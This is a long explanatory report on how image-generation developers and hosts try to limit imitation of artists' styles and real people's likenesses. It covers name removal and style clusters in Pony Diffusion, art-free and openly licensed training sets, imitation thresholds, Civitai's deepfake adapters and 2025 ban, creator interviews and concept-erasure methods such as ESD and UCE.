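Researchers can test whether a model imitates an artist far more directly than whether it produces CSAM, because they are allowed to generate the imitations and show them to people. Copyright does not generally protect a style (Creative Commons, *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI*, 2023), so artists who dislike being imitated depend heavily on what developers choose to build.

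PurpleSmartAI, the company behind the Pony Diffusion models, kept artists' pictures in its training data but deleted their names from the captions. A team of university researchers left art out of their training data, then tried to teach their model individual styles from a few paintings each.

### Pony Diffusion: pictures without names

PurpleSmartAI's Pony Diffusion models draw cartoon, anime and animal characters, including those from *My Little Pony*. The company's founder, who publishes under a pseudonym, was among the first experts to join the Open Model Initiative in June 2024. Version 6 is a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL, so it is not strictly a base model, but people make adapters for it as if it were one. According to *Pony Diffusion V6*, the company trained it on about 2.6 million pictures, removed the artists' names, and ran a programme that let artists opt in or out.

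In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, the founder, AstraliteHeart, explains that artists' names were removed because the model should encourage creativity, not copy other people's styles. Including an artist's name in a prompt raises the general quality of a picture, as users of Rutkowski's name had found. It also steers the model towards what that artist usually draws, so a good pony artist's name produces better ponies. AstraliteHeart thought that losing these effects put the model at a considerable disadvantage. Users of version 6 could describe a style in words instead, which worked adequately, but more advanced methods of style control did not work as well as hoped.

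Removing artists' names from captions leaves their signatures in the images. Version 6 of Pony Diffusion sometimes draws what PurpleSmartAI calls pseudo signatures, which are hard to get rid of by prompting. The model presumably learned them from signed artwork.

Users soon put individual styles back. *The AI Warnings Continue* (March 2024), an article on the My Little Pony fan site Equestria Daily, counted about 25 artists whose styles people had copied with adapters. Training each adapter took 20 to 100 pictures and between an hour and half a day on a gaming graphics card. Most of the artists had stopped drawing ponies, but a few were still posting new work. The site had already received pictures from people pretending to be these artists, and it warned readers about impostors offering commissions.

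AstraliteHeart took the popularity of one large collection of style adapters as evidence that users needed better control over style. If that is right, removing artists' names may have encouraged some of the copying. Someone who only wants consistent, attractive pictures has little reason to train an adapter on a particular artist if the model offers another way to get them.

### Numbered styles

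For version 7, PurpleSmartAI again removed the artists' names, according to the model card, *Pony V7*. This time it replaced them with labels for groups of similar styles, which it calls superartists. The Open Model Initiative had promised to explore something of this kind. The company's *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* sets out how it made the groups:

1. Train a network to recognise which artist made a picture.
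2. Use that network to turn every training picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures in similar styles get similar numbers.
3. Sort the pictures into 2,048 groups according to these numbers.
4. Discard the groups with too little diversity, which left about 1,800.
5. Add the label of the nearest group, such as "style_cluster_430", to each picture's caption.

The developer therefore needed the artists' names to build a replacement for them. The groups don't correspond to artists one for one, because most artists with more than a few dozen works turned out to have more than two main styles, according to an earlier progress report, *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*.

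With about 10 million training pictures, a group would contain some 5,500 on average, far more than most artists produce. That should satisfy the Open Model Initiative's requirement that no label single out one person's work, unless a very prolific artist dominates a group. Before training began, the progress report acknowledged that the groups still needed work to keep them from closely mimicking real artists. The primer does not say how much diversity a group had to have. (Removing names had a side effect too. The company's blocklist had apparently mistaken some characters' names for artists' names and deleted them.)

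The style labels had little effect. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, the developer reports that some ordinary words overpower them, so a prompt containing "portrait" produces something like a photograph whatever style label the user adds. The suspected causes include too little training, problems with the data, and the switch from CLIP to T5, a text encoder trained only on text. Earlier versions could draw a character in a style that no training picture of that character used, but version 7 often could not. Because the numbered styles barely work as styles, it is hard to tell whether they would protect artists.

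PurpleSmartAI offers guidance on training adapters for version 7, although its founder dislikes them and calls them a hack. It plans for version 8 to edit pictures and be able to take its style from a few sample images. A user could then imitate an artist without typing a name or training anything, so deleting the names would be nearly pointless.

### A model trained only on photographs

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, investigated whether a model has to train on art at all before it can pick up a style from a few examples. They built a model called Blank Canvas Diffusion from SA-1B, a collection of about 11 million photographs with machine-written captions. Some of the photographs happened to show art, such as a tapestry on a wall, so the researchers filtered the collection in two stages:

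1. They removed every picture whose caption contained a word such as "painting", "sketch", "logo" or "cubism".
2. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched 30 terms for kinds of art, and removed those with high scores. They chose the cut-offs by looking at pictures, and set them strictly enough to discard a photograph of a man painting.

This left 9.11 million pictures. One of the researchers looked through random samples of 10,000 and found that the share containing art had fallen from 3.15% to 0.71%. Of the 71 pictures with art in the filtered sample, 38 showed sculptures and none showed a painting. At that rate, the full dataset would still have about 65,000 pictures containing art, mostly statues and logos. It could also include two or three thousand paintings that a sample of this size might miss. By comparison, the researchers estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4's training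 data included over 191 million pictures of artwork.

The filter discarded roughly a fifth of the collection, but only about 3% of the collection contained art, so most of the discarded pictures were ordinary photographs. That loss is acceptable when the aim is to keep photographs and there are millions of them. PurpleSmartAI could not use this approach because a model for drawing cartoons has to be trained on them.

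Ren and colleagues also avoided existing components that might have been trained on art. They trained the autoencoder and the denoising network from scratch on filtered photographs and used BERT, a language model trained only on text, as the text encoder. BERT may have learned that Van Gogh painted sunflowers, but it learned nothing about how his paintings look. Creţu and colleagues, by contrast, kept the CLIP encoder when they filtered out images of children.

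To check whether Blank Canvas had hidden knowledge of painting, the researchers used Textual Inversion, which searches for a new "word" that brings out a given style. Given Van Gogh's paintings, the search found a word that worked in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but none that worked in Blank Canvas. The published test covers only one painter, but it suggests that Textual Inversion can still recover a style after artists' names are deleted, but not after the art itself is removed.

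Blank Canvas took 11,432 A100 GPU-hours to train, against 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it generates a narrower range of things well. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it scored 23.60 and Stable Diffusion scored 12.54 on a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. The missing art probably explains little of that gap, because Blank Canvas trained on only about a sixtieth as many pictures.

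### Teaching the model to paint

For each artist, Ren and colleagues trained an adapter on a small set of paintings. They captioned each painting with a plain description of what it shows, such as people walking beside a river, and added "in the style of V* art", where V* is a meaningless string. Training then reduces two errors, or losses, at once:

style loss = (adapted model's prediction, caption with V* − actual noise)²

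content loss = (adapted model's prediction, caption without V* − original model's prediction, caption without V*)²

total loss = style loss + 50 × content loss

The style loss applies the ordinary training loop to these paintings, which teaches the adapter their brushwork and colours. Used alone, it would let the adapter change how the model draws everything, even when a prompt does not mention V*.

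The content loss prevents this. It uses the same noisy painting but leaves V* out of the caption, and penalises the adapter when its prediction differs from the original photograph model's. The adapter can reduce both errors only by making its changes depend on V*, so V* comes to trigger the style and the rest of the prompt keeps its meaning.

When the researchers used the adapters to restyle existing pictures, adding the second term, the content loss, raised the average style score from 0.14 to 0.29. The score comes from a network that compares pictures by style, and a higher score means a closer match. Weighting the content loss at 20 worked as well as weighting it at 50. Attaching the adapter only to the later layers of the denoising network also improved the match, probably because the earlier layers mostly decide the overall layout.

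### Seventeen artists

The main test covered 17 artists with distinctive styles, including Monet, Hokusai, Picasso, Pollock and Warhol. For each artist, the researchers chose 9 to 50 paintings, about 22 on average, that were consistent in colour, brushwork and subject. They then compared new pictures from the adapted model with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name.

The adapted model came closer to the artists' styles, with an average score of 0.34 against 0.22. When participants saw three real paintings and chose which of two generated pictures matched them better, 76.2% preferred the adapted model's. The adapted model followed the rest of the prompt somewhat less closely, scoring 0.21 against 0.26. The text-only encoder may be one reason, since PurpleSmartAI had trouble with T5.

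This comparison favours the adapter because "Picasso" covers seven decades of changing styles, while the adapter learned from a hand-picked set of similar paintings, and the raters judged the results against paintings from that set. The result shows that an adapter trained on a couple of dozen paintings can match a style better than a prompt with the artist's name, but not that a model is better off without art in its training data.

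A smaller comparison of five artists used the same methods on both models, with an average of 15 paintings per artist for the adapter. StyleAligned and StyleID copy the style of a single reference picture without training.

| Method | Pictures needed | Blank Canvas, style score | Stable Diffusion 1.4, style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | About 15 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned | 1 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
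| StyleID | 1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

With one picture and no training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 did far better, because it could draw on all the art it had already learned from. StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion also had the highest style score in the table. In the test with all 17 artists, participants preferred it to the adapted Blank Canvas model, which they chose only 31.5% of the time. (The adapter's higher score on Blank Canvas may partly reflect the fact that the researchers designed it for that model.)

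So removing the art makes imitation only a little harder, since it then takes about fifteen pictures and a short training run of 1,000 steps instead of one picture. The Pony adapters needed a similar number of pictures, even though their base model had trained on a great deal of art.

To investigate how a model can learn to paint from so few examples, Ren and colleagues estimated which training pictures contributed most to a result. The top five were all paintings from the adapter's training set for a Picasso-like picture, but photographs for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein. The estimates are approximate, but they fit the idea that the adapter only has to supply colours, outlines and textures, because the model has already learned from photographs what people, streets and trees look like. The researchers add that photographers make artistic choices in framing and lighting,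 so a collection of photographs is never quite free of art.

Participants still rarely mistook generated pictures for genuine paintings. When comparing the two, they picked the adapted model's picture 17.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 11.1%.

### An artist who agreed

The researchers also trained an adapter on 11 works by Alan Kenny, a living painter, with his permission, and showed him the results. Kenny recognised his own gradations of colour and shape. He thought that if he posted some of the images online, people who knew his work would take them for his. He found the compositions weak compared with his own carefully planned ones. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

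Kenny's case shows how an opt-in system could work. A developer trains a base model without anyone's paintings, and artists who want to take part supply a few of their own to train an adapter. An illustrator could license her adapter to a publisher, and neither would have to rely on a model trained on millions of other people's pictures without permission. Many artists object to that training whether or not anyone types their names.

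But the method doesn't require the artist's agreement. Someone could have trained the same adapter on 11 pictures from a painter's website, and it would have worked just as well. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and say restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style. Artists who sell work online can hardly avoid publishing a dozen pictures of it. Leaving art out of the base model therefore protects artists from users who only type prompts, but does little against anyone willing to train an adapter.

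Blank Canvas makes responsibility clearer. If a model trained on millions of paintings produces a convincing imitation, the developer, the user and the maker of any adapter may all have contributed to it. With Blank Canvas, the style can only have come from the person who collected the paintings for the adapter. That fits the Open Model Initiative's view that people should answer for what they add, at least where someone can find out who made the adapter.

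### Training on openly licensed pictures

Some developers have tried to find a middle course by keeping art in the training data but using only pictures they have permission to use. For *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained a family of models on up to about 70 million pictures that users of the photo-sharing site Flickr had posted under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions. The researchers left out pictures whose licences forbid adaptations. About 25 million of the pictures they kept also allowed commercial use.

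Most of the pictures had no usable captions, so the team used BLIP-2, a captioning model, to write new ones. This removed many names without anyone having to look for them. For example, BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears.

When people compared their pictures, the largest CommonCanvas model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, though it was trained on less than 3% as much data. CommonCanvas was worse at paintings, faces and particular celebrities. The model card for one version, common-canvas' *CommonCanvas-XL-C*, calls its poor performance on some names and celebrities "a feature not a bug".

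The models could still draw some public figures by name, though. Even prompts that named no one, such as one for an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora, could produce pictures resembling Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. One possible reason is that Gokaslan and colleagues used the OpenCLIP text encoder, which was trained on LAION's captioned web pictures. Another is that a photographer's licence covers only the photographer's own rights, so a picture of an actor can be free to reuse without the actor's consent. The model card also warns that users may be able to generate nudity.

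Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024), in *Public Domain 12M*, were stricter about licences. Their dataset has 12.4 million pictures that are in the public domain or whose owners have waived their rights, mostly from museums, archives and Wikimedia Commons. None of the pictures' web addresses appeared in a register where owners can object to AI training. A similar check of CC3M, the web collection that Creţu and colleagues used, had found objections to about a quarter of its pictures.

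This dataset contains a lot of art, most of it old. Meyer and colleagues, from the start-up Spawning, noticed that living artists' names could still get into the captions. A captioning model may label a nineteenth-century landscape with the name of a living painter whose work it resembles. An image model trained on that caption would then respond to her name, and she might reasonably conclude that its developer had trained it on her paintings. Meyer and colleagues call this style leakage. To reduce it, they checked the captions against a list of artists from Midjourney and deleted the names of any who were still alive after 1954. That should remove Picasso's name and leave Van Gogh's. Names missing from Midjourney's list could remain in the captions.

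The dataset does not exclude people's likenesses or pictures of children as such. The team removed pictures that a classifier rated more than 50% likely to be explicit, and removed non-artistic nude photographs by hand, but did not try to remove nudes from art. They warn that copyright status does not settle questions of privacy or safety, and let the public flag pictures for removal. They acknowledge that their captioning model was trained on copyrighted material.

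Spawning planned to build an opt-in market on a base model called Public Diffusion. In its *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, Jordan Meyer says artists would fine-tune the model on their own work, set a price for the resulting style plug-in, and receive most of the subscription fees. Anyone with a couple of dozen of an artist's pictures could probably train a similar plug-in for free, so customers would not need to pay to imitate the style. They might well pay for the artist's approval, or for a plug-in trained on better pictures than they could find themselves.

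## Likenesses of real people and the sites that share adapters

An artist who sells a style plug-in can decide who may use it, but most people whose faces appear in photographs on the web can't control models trained on them because they don't know the models exist. The Open Model Initiative wanted a base model that could not depict real people without their consent. A developer could attempt this in several ways, but each is expensive or incomplete.

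### Ways to leave a person out

A developer could delete every picture of a person from the training data, so that the model has nothing to learn their face from. But the developer would have to recognise that person in group photographs, film stills and crowds, and would lose everything else in those pictures.

Deleting a person's name from the captions but keeping the pictures probably does little harm to image quality, though the model can no longer illustrate a news story about that person. But, as with artists' names, the model still learns from the pictures.

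Blurring faces in the training images keeps the scenes and hides who is in them. But a model trained on these images would probably generate people with blurred faces, which would make it useless for portraits.

Leaving out all pictures of people, as OpenAI did for the small GLIDE model, protects everyone equally but removes most of the data. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, ran face detection on 100,000 random pictures from the English-language part of LAION's collection and found faces in about 57,000. At that rate, removing every picture with a face would eliminate about 1.3 billion of that part's 2.3 billion pictures, and removing every picture with a person would eliminate more.

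The developer could ask for permission instead, but would first have to find out who is in the pictures, and captions are unreliable for this. When Verma and colleagues searched captions for the names of people and artists, on average only 60% of the matching pictures showed the person or the artist's work. A wedding photograph would need the consent of every guest in it. Someone may also withdraw consent after training, when deleting their pictures from the training data no longer changes the model.

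An opt-out list would also require people who want to be left alone to give the developer a photograph, because the developer can exclude them only by recognising them, which means comparing the photograph with every face in the collection.

Recording consent is feasible when the pictures come from a known source, such as a film studio, which knows who its actors are. Metaphysic told Portnoff that its contracts require the film studios it works for to get consent from the people shown, both for the footage and for anything derived from it. Recording consent for pictures from the web is harder because nobody has a list of the people in them.

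### How many pictures teach a model a face

If a model learns a face only after seeing it many times, a developer might be able to keep some pictures of everyone. In the published version of *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated the limit, which they call the imitation threshold. It is the smallest number of training pictures of a person that lets a model produce a recognisable likeness when given that person's name. They define the threshold for an artist's style in the same way.

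The most reliable way to find the threshold would be to train a series of models that differ only in how many pictures of one person they see. If each new model halved the remaining range, about 17 would be enough to search up to 100,000 pictures, but the researchers put the cost at $10 million. They used existing models instead and compared people who already appeared in the training data different numbers of times:

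1. Choose 400 celebrities, from people with no pictures in the training data to people with hundreds of thousands.
2. Search the captions for each name, and use face recognition to discard pictures that don't show the person.
3. Have the model generate 1,000 pictures of each celebrity from five prompts that contain the name.
4. Score how closely the generated faces match the most similar training pictures.
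5. Put the celebrities in order of their picture counts, and find the point where the average score jumps.

Suppose people with 50, 100 and 200 pictures score 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and people with 400, 800 and 1,600 score 0.24, 0.27 and 0.25. The score then jumps somewhere between 200 and 400 pictures. With 400 people instead of six, a standard statistical method can locate the jump more precisely.

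This approach assumes that one celebrity with 300 pictures is a fair stand-in for another who might have had 300. The result is therefore an estimate for celebrities in general and doesn't apply exactly to any one of them. The researchers repeated the procedure for 400 politicians and for two groups of 400 artists, using four models:

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
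|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The model probably needs fewer pictures of politicians than of celebrities because politicians more often appear alone. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures. One celebrity had 706 pictures but was alone in only six, and the model drew her badly.

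The higher thresholds for Stable Diffusion 2.1 fit users' complaints that it had trouble with celebrities. Verma and colleagues suspect the new text encoder is the cause, as Emad Mostaque did. But they counted pictures in all of LAION-5B, while Stability AI had trained version 2 on a filtered subset. Their counts include some pictures the model was not trained on, so its true thresholds may be lower.

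People's judgements mostly agreed with the estimates. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and half below it. Their ratings matched the predicted side of the threshold 82.5% of the time. For art, a single expert agreed with the estimates on 95% of 20 styles.

### What a cap on pictures would achieve

These results suggest that a developer could limit the number of pictures per person. The limit would have to be well below the thresholds in the table because the estimates are uncertain. For politicians in Stable Diffusion 1.1, the estimated threshold is 284 pictures, plus or minus 87, and subtracting twice that margin leaves 110. Newer models may also learn from fewer examples, and the researchers say they can't predict how the thresholds would change for larger models.

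A cap allows for more filtering mistakes than a rule that every picture must be removed. If a filter finds 95% of someone's 2,000 pictures, the 100 that remain are under the limit of 110. For the most famous people, 95% isn't nearly enough. The researchers counted about 362,000 pictures of Donald Trump, so the same filter would leave about 18,000. It would have to find 99.97% of his pictures to get down to 110.

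The developer would still have to identify people to count their pictures, and names alone are unreliable. The researchers first found only 172 pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton, far below the threshold, yet the model drew her much better than celebrities with similar counts. She had long been known as Thandie Newton, and the researchers found another 12,177 pictures under that spelling. The text encoder produces nearly the same numbers for both spellings, so what the model learned from one name also worked for the other. Capping or deleting only the pictures found under "Thandiwe" would have had almost no effect on how well the model drew her.

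Face recognition could find pictures whose captions give a different name or none, but it may work less well for some demographic groups. The first model that Verma and colleagues tried was poor at telling people in certain groups apart, and they had to replace it. A cap that relied on such a model would protect some groups less than others.

Verma and colleagues propose using the thresholds as evidence in copyright and privacy complaints. A count far above the threshold would support a claim that the model can imitate someone. A count below it is weaker evidence for the developer, because the threshold describes a group rather than any one person, and overlooking a person's second name can make the count far too low.

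The thresholds also apply only to a model's original training, where a few hundred pictures are mixed in with hundreds of millions of others. As a check, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on concepts it had not seen before and found that each needed about 250 pictures, while DreamBooth needs three to five. They explained in the first version of their paper that they were not studying how to teach a model one subject from very few examples.

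A cap therefore does little for people who are not famous. Someone with a dozen pictures in the training data is already far below it, and personalisation would still work on her, as it did on the child actors in Creţu and colleagues' test.

### Deepfakes on Demand

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute used Civitai's public data to count the models whose uploaders had tagged them "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads, from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. Four in five were tagged as LoRA adapters. According to many of the descriptions, the model had learned its subject from as few as 20 pictures, fewer than many people have on their social media profiles.

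The researchers classify all of these as deepfake models, whether or not the pictures were sexual, because nearly all were designed to make realistic pictures of identifiable people. They found no sign that those people had agreed.

The tag misses models that uploaders labelled differently or shared privately. Downloads are an even rougher measure of harm, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons.

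To find out who the models depicted, they also manually reviewed 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, leaving out rarely used ones. They identified 2,083 models of real people, 96% of which depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

Most of the women in the top 100 worked in film, television or music, but 14 were performers in adult films and 13 were internet personalities. More than 1,000 models in the full count had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. A list of celebrities to exclude would probably not have named her.

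The number of models meant for sexual images is harder to determine. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people at the time, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that purpose. Still, the preference for women suggests that sexual use was common.

A small group uploaded many of the models. About 2,800 users had uploaded celebrity models; half had uploaded only one, and a single user had uploaded 975. Tips seem unlikely to have been the main motive, because all the models together had earned about $1,500 worth of Civitai's virtual currency, or roughly four cents each. Some people did pay for particular models, though. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, Civitai let users offer rewards for models they wanted, and at least one reward was for a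 model of a person with no significant public presence online.

Uploads of celebrity adapters rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the growth to Flux's better pictures and the lower cost of adapting it. A new base model can increase the number of unwanted likenesses even if its developer never trained it on the people depicted.

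### What the hosts allowed

Most of these models were on Civitai, and about one in ten in the hand-labelled set was on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules already forbade publishing content without the explicit consent of the people it represented, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there, none with any mention of consent. The site appeared to act mainly when someone reported a model.

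Civitai's rules were looser: they banned sexual pictures of real people and let anyone request the removal of their likeness, but did not clearly ban a model that could produce such pictures if its sample images were harmless. Civitai also prohibited realistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them, which suggests that a host can enforce a rule about likenesses when it is determined to.

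Portnoff accepted Civitai's position that it had no training data to clean because it built no models. That is fair for base models, but every adapter also has training data, usually collected by someone who had not signed any pledge.

Civitai didn't need to see an adapter's training data to identify a likeness, because uploaders usually named the adapter after the person it depicted. A host can find most such adapters by reading their titles, which is far easier than recognising an adapter trained on CSAM. Asking the uploader to prove consent would be harder, but each check would involve one uploader and one person rather than billions of pictures.

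Civitai also ran models on its own computers, where it could check what users did. It told Portnoff that it compared the pictures they uploaded with a database of "known individuals", to prevent sexual deepfakes of those people. Like an exclusion in the base model, such a check only covers people someone has thought to list.

### Civitai's ban

In 2025 Civitai changed its rules, mainly because of its payment companies. It first stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and in May it announced that it would pause card payments from the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

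On 22 May, in *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including private individuals. The rule applied however harmless the picture was. Civitai described the change as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies and said it had to finish that week. It also cited new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. (Several of these laws concern intimate images made without consent.)

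For a short time after the announcement, uploaders could still access their own models, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had copied more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, despite that site's rules on consent. This is about one seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai five months earlier. The true share was probably smaller, because people kept uploading new models to Civitai until the ban.

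Other Civitai users moved to a competing site, which soon restricted models of celebrities as well. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site, which called its restrictions temporary, was also responding to payment companies.

The ban made these models harder to find and presumably stopped some casual users. Its effect on the number of deepfakes is much less certain, because people could keep the copies they had already downloaded and could still train new adapters. But most people who use adapters don't make them. Models from the roughly 2,800 uploaders had been downloaded nearly 15 million times, so a host that removes those models can affect many more people than it bans.

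Payment companies influenced Civitai more than its earlier promises about likenesses did. Their pressure works only while a site depends on them, and they aren't accountable to the people in the pictures. They also have little reason to distinguish a sexual deepfake from a harmless portrait, which probably helps explain why Civitai removed both.

### What people who make models feel responsible for

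*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image models and share them. Seventeen did it as a hobby alongside other jobs. Their models' subjects included anime characters, hairstyles, fashion and realistic portraits. The researchers showed them guidelines, based on Civitai's, that listed models of real people among those creators should not release.

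All 19 agreed that models which produce sexual images of children or realistic depictions of identifiable people could cause further harm once they were public. Twelve wanted websites to ban models capable of serious harm. The other seven had reservations about strict rules, partly because they had built their models on other people's without knowing what those had been trained on, so they couldn't be confident that their own were safe. One, who makes football memes from pictures of players, thought a ban on depicting real people would treat him unfairly.

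Many participants thought their responsibility ended when they released a model. They would choose suitable training pictures, test the results and write instructions, but they held users responsible for what they made. "I can't control how every user plays it," one said. This is close to the Open Model Initiative's position on its base model, except that here the person disclaiming responsibility did the fine-tuning. If the user is anonymous and the host didn't train the model, someone whose likeness is misused may find nobody willing to take responsibility.

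Participants worried about misuse partly because it affected them. Several wanted to trace how others used their models, block abusive users and receive credit. One had found pornographic pictures made with his model without his consent. Yet participants often scraped training pictures from the web without confirming that they had permission, and some considered this fair use because the model mixed many sources.

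The groups where they shared advice had their own rules, mostly against copying another member's model or failing to give credit. Kang and colleagues found that these groups did not strictly enforce bans on harmful models unless the harm affected a member. A woman depicted in someone's adapter is unlikely to belong to the group, so its rules would do little to protect her.

The study probably gives a favourable picture of people who make models. Someone who trains sexual deepfakes has little reason to discuss it with researchers for a $35 gift card, and the researchers noticed that people in their pilot interviews tended to give socially acceptable answers. The study also covers only the United States. Creators in the United Kingdom may have different views because Civitai has withdrawn from the country, which Kang and colleagues attribute to its Online Safety Act.

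Six of the 19 shared some of their models only in private channels with people they trusted, to avoid having their work copied or having to answer to strangers. This need not involve anything harmful, but a public website's rules don't apply to models shared this way, and Hawkins and colleagues' count would not have included them.

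## Erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4: how concept erasure works

People usually object to a model after its developer has finished training it. An illustrator finds her name in strangers' prompts, or an actor sees a convincing generated photo of himself. Filtering the training data after each complaint would mean retraining the model every time, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that creators should be able to opt out at any time, and propose concept erasure as a way to honour their requests with less computation. Their method changes the finished model's weights and takes about five minutes per concept.

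Erasure also requires little from the person who objects, since most methods need only a name, whereas an opt-out list for faces would need a photograph. But it doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model has to erase the concept before release or wait for the next version.

Vincent van Gogh's style has become a standard test, probably because it is easy to recognise and researchers don't need his permission to use it. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses it as a test case, along with the styles of Monet and Picasso.

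### Steering away from the name

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, reverses the effect of a name. Where classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of the difference that a prompt makes, ESD trains the model to subtract one:

new prediction for "Van Gogh" = old prediction without prompt − η × (old prediction for "Van Gogh" − old prediction without prompt)

The number η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes. A single step works like this:

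1. The changing copy starts to draw a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway, while the picture is still noisy.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without.
3. The program combines the two predictions with the formula above.
4. The changing copy makes its own prediction for "Van Gogh", and training adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the result of step 3.

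Suppose one number in the frozen copy's prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At η = 1, the changing copy learns to predict 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 with the prompt. If a user then generates an image with a guidance strength of 7, and the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.5, where the original model would have given 0.9. Including the name in the prompt now moves the picture away from Van Gogh's style, and stronger guidance moves it further away.

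ESD divides each picture's probability of appearing by the probability that it matches the label "Van Gogh", raised to the power η. If two pictures were equally likely before, and the label has a 90% probability of fitting the first and a 10% probability of fitting the second, the second becomes nine times as likely as the first at η = 1. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the training step 1,000 times for each concept, and needed no paintings because the model generated the training examples.

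The result depends on which weights the developer changes. Changing only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoising network, removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and had little effect on other painters' styles. Changing the other layers removed parts of his style from many other artists' pictures too. The researchers therefore recommend changing the cross-attention layers to erase an artist's style, and the other layers to erase nudity, which a model should avoid even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

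They tested the first version on four modern artists and a manga series. Thirteen participants saw five real works by one artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Genuine works by that artist averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and genuine works by similar artists 3.16. After erasure, the imitations averaged 1.12.

The researchers compared ESD with data filtering as ways to reduce nudity. On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and in 417 from version 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data. After ESD, version 1.4 produced 134 such pictures. A short edit can therefore suppress more nudity than expensive filtering of the training data, at least when people only type prompts.

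Strengthening the erasure by raising η from 1 to 10 removed more nudity (92%, up from 83%), but increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. ESD also erased some concepts only partly. When it was used to erase churches, the model sometimes still generated the buildings, but without crosses.

### Replacing Van Gogh with "painting"

ESD steers the model away from a concept without specifying what to draw instead. Concept ablation, a method from Kumari and colleagues, replaces the unwanted concept with a broader one, called the anchor. The anchor is "painting" for Van Gogh and "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet.

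The original model first generates 1,000 ordinary paintings from 200 prompts. The program adds noise to one of them and has the model predict that noise with two captions, such as "painting of olive trees" and "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh". Training then reduces the difference:

loss = size of (prediction with the plain caption − prediction with Van Gogh's name)

The model's prediction for the plain caption is a fixed target, so training changes only the response to Van Gogh's name. A second loss term trains the model on the ordinary paintings with their plain captions to preserve its ability to generate paintings. Someone who asks for olive trees by Van Gogh should then get a competent painting of olive trees in no particular artist's style.

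Kumari and colleagues also tried training the model to do badly on pictures of the unwanted concept, but this damaged closely related concepts, such as other breeds of cat. Changing only a name's embedding in the text encoder worked for the exact name but was less reliable when users misspelled it. Changing the cross-attention layers worked better on misspellings but did slightly more damage to related concepts.

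### Solving for the new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training altogether. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, in under a minute. In these layers, a table of weights W multiplies c, the text encoder's numbers for a word, and the result Wc influences the picture. The developer makes one list of names to erase and another of names to preserve, and looks for the W that minimises

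sum over erased names of (Wc − W_old × c_art)² + sum over preserved names of (Wc − W_old × c)²

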